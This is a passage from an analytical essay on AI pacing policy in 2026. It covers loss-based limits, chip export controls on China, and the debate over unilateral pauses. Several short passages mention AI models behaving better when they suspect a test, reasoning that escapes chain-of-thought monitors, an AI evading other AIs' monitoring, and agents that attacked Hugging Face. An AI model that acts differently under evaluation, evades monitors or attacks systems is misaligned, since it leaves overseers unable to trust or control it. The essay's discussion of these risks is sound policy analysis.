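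That contrast is less convincing for a model that a company keeps to itself, because no customer would notice if the model did badly on a test. Davidmanheim also thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, though easy to sabotage. Embedded evaluators could look for sabotage of either measure, but they might struggle to prove that an odd choice in pretraining had no honest purpose.

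His third objection is that a limit on loss could make models less safe, because companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them more with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and more training would increase the harm from a flawed reward in any of them.

As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores for four recent models, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scores 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scores 3.10, Opus 5.5 scores 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scores 2.67. The larger pretrained models apparently behave better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. It may have behaved better for that reason.

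In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki raises a serious opposing concern that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to check. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they check. Neither has shown which danger is greater. Since each thinks the other's preferred kind of training carries the bigger risk, limiting both kinds would make more sense than limiting one.

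Kaplan's alternative comes close to that. 机器之心 reports that he would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models, and a waiting period would give them time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

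This is much more specific than Amodei's fifth principle because it defines what to measure, but it sets no thresholds. Congress or the companies would still have to decide whether a model that scores 190 on Anthropic's index may be deployed, and what its developer would have to prove first.

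## China, and the choice between slowing and stopping

Any limit Congress sets would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's leading AI developers. If American companies slow down for long enough, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei is determined to prevent that, but some of his critics think building the technology too soon is the greater danger, whoever builds it.

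### September's third step

The third step of the September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments, and Amodei accepted that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. He does not seem to have expected much cooperation soon. In a CBS News interview after the essay, he would grant only that the US and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons, according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. That would be one of the easier treaties to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons or would lose an advantage by banning them. A pacing deal would require both countries to give up something they value, and each would need to check activity in the other's data centres.

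In the meantime, Amodei wanted to hold China back. He wanted Washington to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also asked it to act against chip smugglers and keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He called for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He thought that if Washington and the companies did all this well, America's lead would widen "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

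His reason was that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in two ways. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI because they would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. If they kept control, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment. Shultz also objects that American companies are hardly avoiding those risks themselves, which is hard to answer after the attack on Hugging Face.

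China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes several experts, including Xiang Ligang, who pointed out that Amodei says he needs China's cooperation while asking Washington to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would gain from restrictions on them.

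A state newspaper can be expected to attack any export control, but Xiang has a point. Still, export controls and negotiations can coexist. In the 1970s, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union while it and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Controls can even help negotiators, who can offer to lift them in return for concessions. But when Amodei restated his third step in November, he wanted talks with China while "holding the line on export controls", which seems to rule out such an offer.

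### The three bills and the rule on rented chips

In the second essay, Amodei says little more about coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks domestic measures alone can make the risks very small. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The September essay already listed most of these ways, but Amodei now names three bills he wants Congress to pass.

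The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location and sellers to report any that turned up in the wrong place.

Many of the best chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML and from Japanese firms, so American controls on these machines leave a gap unless the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt similar ones. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt such controls and, if they refused, would have the United States extend its own controls to their machines.

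None of the three was law at the start of December. Mowshowitz lists them under the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Congress passes it almost every year, so members use it to pass measures that might stall on their own. As of 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in that bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

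A Chinese company can also train a model on American chips without importing any, by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

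*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is roughly right, the rule could slow China sooner than the MATCH Act would, because controls on machines mainly affect chips that China has yet to make.

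| How a Chinese developer could keep up | Measure against it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy American AI chips | AI OVERWATCH Act | Before Congress |
| Smuggle them | Chip Security Act | Before Congress |
| Make chips with imported machines | MATCH Act | Before Congress |
| Rent chips in another country | Licensing rule | In force since 19 November |
| Train on the answers of American models | Companies' terms of use and technical blocks | In use, with disputed effect |
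| Steal model weights | Security at the companies | Under way at Anthropic |

Distillation is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic was already arguing in July that Chinese rivals were using it to close the gap quickly (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

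Shultz thinks distillation is a commercial concern and not a threat to national security, but it could be both. If Chinese companies stay close behind because of distillation, stopping it would give American companies more customers and more room to slow down.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauds the channel in a footnote to his second essay.

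Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

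A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. If July's agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Washington would have needed a quick way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline wouldn't slow AI development in either country. To do that, the two countries would have to agree on what to limit and let inspectors count the chips in each other's data centres, and neither has announced anything like this.

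### What a lead of 6 to 12 months allows

Amodei's estimate of the American lead, which Parekh reports, is hard to check. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models in July. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said China could catch up as soon as this year, a remark that Global Times repeats. But Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so comparing public models may understate the American lead.

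It also isn't clear what kind of lead is meant. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Being a few months ahead on benchmarks does not give a country the capacity to build drones. Bauschard prefers to ask whether one side can do something to the other that the other cannot counter. By that standard, China could pull slightly ahead on benchmarks without being able to dominate anyone.

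Suppose, though, that Amodei is right to treat the American lead as the limit on a slowdown, that China is nine months behind, and that both countries have been improving their models at the same speed. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months' progress. Either way, American companies are nine months behind their old schedule when China catches up. As long as China continues at full speed, they can spread the slowdown over a longer period, but they cannot gain more time than the length of their lead.

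Export controls change this by slowing China. Let *L* be the lead in months, *r* the new American speed and *c* the new Chinese speed, each as a fraction of the old common speed. The gap closes by *c* − *r* each month, so China draws level after *L*/(*c* − *r*) months. American companies fall behind their old schedule by 1 − *r* each month, so the time gained is

*L*(1 − *r*)/(*c* − *r*).

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time gained with a 6-month lead | Time gained with a 12-month lead |
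|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Unchanged | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | Unchanged | 6 months | 12 months |
| Full stop | Three quarters | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 12 months | 24 months |

The last row matches the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September, without requiring an agreement with Beijing. If American companies slowed only to three quarters of their old speed, they could keep their lead indefinitely. This is the best argument for combining a slowdown with export controls, and it favours slowing over stopping.

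The three-quarters figure is invented, however, and the lead may not widen in time. Amodei expected his measures to take three to five years to widen it, yet he thinks full RSI may be possible in the near future. The table also assumes that American companies are willing to use up their whole lead. Amodei is not willing to do that, and it would leave them no lead for the most dangerous period. On the other hand, Chinese companies that learn from American models would presumably slow down too if those models improved more slowly or stayed inside the companies that made them.

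Bauschard raises a different worry about widening the lead. A 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Amodei's policy includes both a slowdown, which makes such action less likely, and a fast-growing American lead, which makes it more likely.

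### Slowing, pausing or stopping

In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

That promise does not fit easily with his worry about authoritarian states. If Anthropic stopped because it had concluded that nobody could build AI safely, its rivals and the Chinese government could keep building it. Amodei evidently accepts that past some level of danger a company should stop regardless of what others do. He therefore shares that principle with the people who want him to stop today, but disagrees with them about how dangerous the work is now. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

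The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that America was serious, and the government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would have American companies resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. The companies would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

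A separate argument concerns what a company should do if no government acts. A few weeks before Amodei's second essay, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by people who worry about AI, published a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others will race on without them, their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for other countries.

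Alexander divides the alternatives into two. Plan A is a global pause, which he prefers but thinks unlikely. Plan C covers what to do without one. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) sets out a version of Plan C in which the careful companies get as far ahead as they can. On the brink of dangerous superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves and put everything into making one AI safe, then release it just before the careless companies catch up.

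| | What to do now | What to do if rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down and restrict China's access to chips | Slow by no more than the lead |
| AI Futures Project | Pause, and seek a deal with China | Resume, as slowly as possible without losing |
| Alexander | Seek a mutual pause while preparing for Plan C | Stay ahead, then spend the lead on alignment |
| Häggström | Stop | Stay stopped |
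| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Go as fast as possible | The same |

### How long alignment will take

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with the safety research. Most of their disagreement about China follows from this difference. A slowdown at home with effective export controls might provide two years. But if the work takes ten, no plausible American lead would be long enough, and a deal with China becomes necessary, however difficult.

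In the simple model above, the full pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would use up a 6-month lead in six months, so talks with China would have to succeed quickly. The first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate. If talks with China took that long, the American companies would have no lead left when they resumed work, and so no room for the slow development that the group wants as its fallback. Lifland could fairly reply that a few months' lead was never going to be enough, but that would convince only people who already share his estimate of how long alignment takes.

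The same estimate matters to the argument over SURA. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that many of the good futures come from Plan C, and that telling everyone to stop ruins Plan C for a better chance at Plan A.

To take an invented example, suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. Otherwise Plan C happens, and the chance of survival is 50%. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. Now suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 15% but drives careful people out of the leading companies, which lowers the chance of survival under Plan C to 45%. The overall chance falls to about 52%, so the campaign would have done harm.

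If Plan C offered only a 10% chance of survival, the same campaign would cut it to 9%, but the overall chance would rise from 18% to about 21%. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions should therefore support SURA even if Alexander is right about its side effects.

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that SURA harms Plan C. He thinks extreme forms might, but he expects reasonable ones to help Plan C too, though he is unsure. If he is right, the campaign in the example would be worthwhile whatever Plan C's chances were.

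Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side for a different reason. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He thinks the most likely threat is an AI that escapes other AIs' monitoring for long enough to do great damage, and that companies can reduce this risk by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when something looks wrong, but only if they have a lead. Amodei's view is similar, except that he now thinks the dangerous period may be months away.

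### Whether rivals would follow

Amodei and Alexander both assume that most rivals would carry on if one company stopped, and people inside the companies tend to agree. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

The signatories asked only for the option of slowing down, and some added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

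The letter can support either side. It suggests that many employees at rival companies would sympathise with a company that slowed down. Yet some of the signatories run these companies or direct their research, and even they felt unable to slow down alone. Alexander could cite that as proof of the pressure, and his critics could answer that these signatories are themselves creating the pressure they describe.

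Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, reasons in the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which he writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He expects AI to match his own skill within a year and says he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. He worries about an Anthropic lead as Amodei worries about a Chinese one. Neither can make a deal by himself, but Liu's post is a reason to doubt that Chinese developers are less troubled by the race than American ones.

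No frontier company has tried stopping completely, so nobody knows how the others would respond. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a way to find out. One company would announce that it had stopped training frontier models, and perhaps all capabilities research, and would move its staff to alignment and products. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume. Irving thinks Alexander's arguments fail against this kind of pause, because the careful company stays in business and gives up only part of its lead.

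A company might instead promise to pause as soon as its rivals do. Irving argues that this may not be easier than pausing first, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped. Companies seldom act on evidence like that. A company that pauses first can define the pause around its own teams and start the next day.

The trial would have to be short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for alignment work when it matters. If so, Anthropic could lose first place during a two-month trial pause. But such a short lead is an even bigger problem for Plan C, which relies on the careful companies having time to work on alignment just before superintelligence. With a month or less, they would need OpenAI or Google to pause with them, which is the kind of cooperation Alexander does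 not want to count on.

### What one company's exit would achieve

Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes quotes the passage in a commentary on Amodei's first essay and wonders whether the measures Amodei proposes are adequate to the risk.

One employee's resignation gives some evidence about the "raise awareness" half of SURA. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on 8 September. By mid-September, the post had been viewed 172 million times (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Anthropic could replace him, but a very large audience learned from his post that people who build AI fear it.

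Amodei's first essay appeared four days later. He gives other reasons for writing it, so crediting Coxon would go too far, but Mowshowitz seems right that resigning in public gets attention. A whole company stopping would presumably get far more, but it could stop only once, and it would lose its influence on its rivals and the revenue that pays for its safety research.

Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it, regardless of such calculations. He faults Amodei for wanting the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but refusing to adopt one without a guarantee that OpenAI will do the same. Alexander would reply that stopping might not delay the outcome and might put it in worse hands. Häggström's principle is strongest if Anthropic's work brings the danger closer, and METR's finding that the company's pace has roughly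 doubled suggests that it does.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C is a rule that any group could adopt. He reduces it to the claim that "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". An American nationalist or a Chinese official could say the same. If everyone who trusts themselves speeds up, they produce the race they all say they fear. Buterin borrows this test from Alexander himself, who had earlier urged people to fight only with weapons that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument. Buterin holds his view with "medium confidence" and thinks anyone more certain about the future of AI is crazy.

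Alexander replied that he does want cooperation, preferably a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

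Pace offers other comparisons. In one, a drug cartel is arming itself to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger the Ukrainians, but a doomsday device is just as deadly if the better side has it. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company can probably control what it builds, and otherwise Pace's do. The moral argument therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz, who has written about alignment as much as anyone here, says he is very uncertain about that.

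### Huang's case against slowing

Unlike everyone else in this dispute, Jensen Huang rejects the premise that AI is dangerous enough to justify delay. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, dates Huang's dissent to two days before Amodei's first essay. Huang thinks the industry should go as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developers make it safe by working in the open.

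Huang has also opposed the export controls Amodei relies on. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had cost American companies sales and spurred Chinese firms to develop their own chips. He has an interest in ending the controls, since Nvidia would sell many more chips without them, but they do give China a reason to become self-sufficient, and over ten years he may turn out to be right. Amodei cares most about the next year or two, however, and Moonshot's reported fear of losing its rented Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese companies cannot yet replace them.

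Others oppose a slowdown because they think America must win the race. Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump on this in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A slowdown would be a gift to China if American companies slowed by more than their lead, but Amodei's plan forbids that.

Huang's case is weakest on safety. His rule against releasing unsafe products would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. Such a rule might be enough if customer misuse were the only danger.
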